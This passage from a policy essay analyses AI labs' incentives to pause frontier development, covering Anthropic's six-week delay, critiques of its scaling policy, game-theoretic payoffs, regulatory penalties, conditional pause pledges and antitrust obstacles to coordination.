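Then, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, while Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company can extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no particular incident had caused it.

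Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened. If pausing alone were worth 0, investors should have sold. One morning's share price is weak evidence, because the delay was short and investors may have liked the rest of the announcement. Anthropic was also well placed to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that the company was winning the race. Staff moves are a better measure of what Anthropic gave up. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

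The delay suggests that the value of pausing alone depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the lab is. Suppose that in the second game, a short pause while the rival continues is worth 1.8 instead of 0. The lab then needs to be only about 29% sure that its rival will pause too. A lab that refuses to stop for a year may still be willing to stop for six weeks, so the claim that "we cannot pause alone" is too broad.

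### The critics and the replies

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0. They feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger because it is costly, whereas publishing a Risk Report is not. They became more positive on closer reading. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would break or argue its way out of. They still wanted Anthropic to make more unilateral commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. The company would continue to choose its goals and judge its own progress.

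In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than hiding it, but he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. People relied partly on that understanding when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or stop criticising it. Mowshowitz's objection would hold even if withdrawing the promise was the right decision, because people now have less reason to trust the next promise by any lab.

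Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, though ambiguous, were meant to trigger that alarm. Williams and Freund's point about incentives fairly answers part of this worry, because a threshold is little use if the lab that set it has a reason to remove it.

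Anthropic's staff gave different replies. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued that companies choosing binding commitments years in advance know too little and may choose badly. Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the original lines were clear and had never said they would not move. Thomas thought version 3.0 was a better policy but felt something like grief for the first one. He accepted that he and many colleagues had made the first version sound much more ironclad than it was, which he called "pretty poor judgement".

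Karnofsky's argument is good, and the trouble with the biological tests supports it, but it applies to every promise about the future, including the new ones. A company could deal with the problem by committing to a procedure for changing a promise instead of to the promise's content. The procedure could require long public notice before any change, which would also have suited Google's weapons pledge. Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public learned of it on the day it took effect.

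Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant sacrifice to itself. A six-week delay that coincided with a 7% rise in the share price probably doesn't meet that condition, though an extension in January might.

### Rules that bind every lab

Penalties can change the first game. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any lab that continues, continuing alone is worth 2.5 and continuing together is worth 0.5, so a lab will pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause too. With a penalty above 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The penalty has to be large compared with what a lab gains by continuing, and the fines of about $1 million in the new state laws are tiny by that standard.

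Amodei proposed federal legislation in November with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should be a minimum which states can exceed. He also notes that by racing for the lead in order to set an example, Anthropic pulls its rivals into both the race for the lead and the race to set an example.

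The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September Donald Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation, and at the end of the month he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord without penalties does not change the first game, but it could help in the second if the audits give each lab better evidence about the others.

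American law would not bind Chinese developers, who are closing the gap with models that anyone can download. A domestic rule can still help if American labs mostly fear each other, though this probably depends on the length of the delay. With a lead of several months, American labs would still be ahead after a 60-day wait but not after a two-year halt.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Without a law, labs can promise to pause if the others do. Anthropic's appendix is an early attempt at such a promise, but it requires evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so the least careful lab can free every other lab from the promise. Two labs with identical conditional promises may also each wait for the other to pause first.

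Fundraisers have solved a similar problem with pledges that fall due only if enough other people pledge. Labs could sign a pause that takes effect on a fixed date once, say, four named companies have joined, with a neutral body to announce that the condition is met. It would also help to start with a smaller step, such as a two-week delay that the companies might lengthen only after everyone had complied, because a lab needs less trust in the others when it would lose less by pausing alone.

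Labs would have to be able to check whether their rivals were keeping to a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedding outside evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. To avoid the effect that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, the evaluators could tell rivals whether a lab was keeping to the pause without revealing how capable its models were. So far, evaluators at different labs have different levels of access, which makes their reports hard to compare.

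In its October roadmap, Anthropic said it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Agreements and antitrust law

The most direct remedy is for the labs to agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A good motive may not justify such an agreement. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left such judgements to Congress.

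In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Another Lawfare article pointed out that fear of an investigation can discourage cooperation even where the law would allow it.

Amodei raised the problem in his September essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably the same day, 12 September. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies six days later. The plaintiffs argue that the leaders'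 public exchange was an illegal agreement and that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. In the games, however, a lab loses most by slowing down alone. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, it permits each lab to slow down alone but prohibits the coordination that would make the loss tolerable.

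The suit may well fail, because courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and four executives who say similar things in public on the same day may simply agree with the same essay. It can still discourage labs from coordinating, since their lawyers can now point to a real case when somebody suggests a joint meeting about the pace of development.

A waiver is risky because companies allowed to discuss slowing down could also discuss prices, or agree on a pace that keeps newcomers behind. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf's observation about Anthropic's lead is also relevant, because a joint slowdown tends to preserve the companies' order at the time it starts.

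Guidance from regulators would be a more modest step than a waiver. Under an existing procedure, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The labs could ask about sharing test methods, reporting incidents and checking each other's safeguards, all of which are easier to defend than a limit on output. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. Only Congress can fully protect an agreement on pace, and if it is willing to act, it could instead set the same waiting period for every lab. The companies may lawfully lobby for such a rule together, and the subscribers' lawyers have said they do not object to that.
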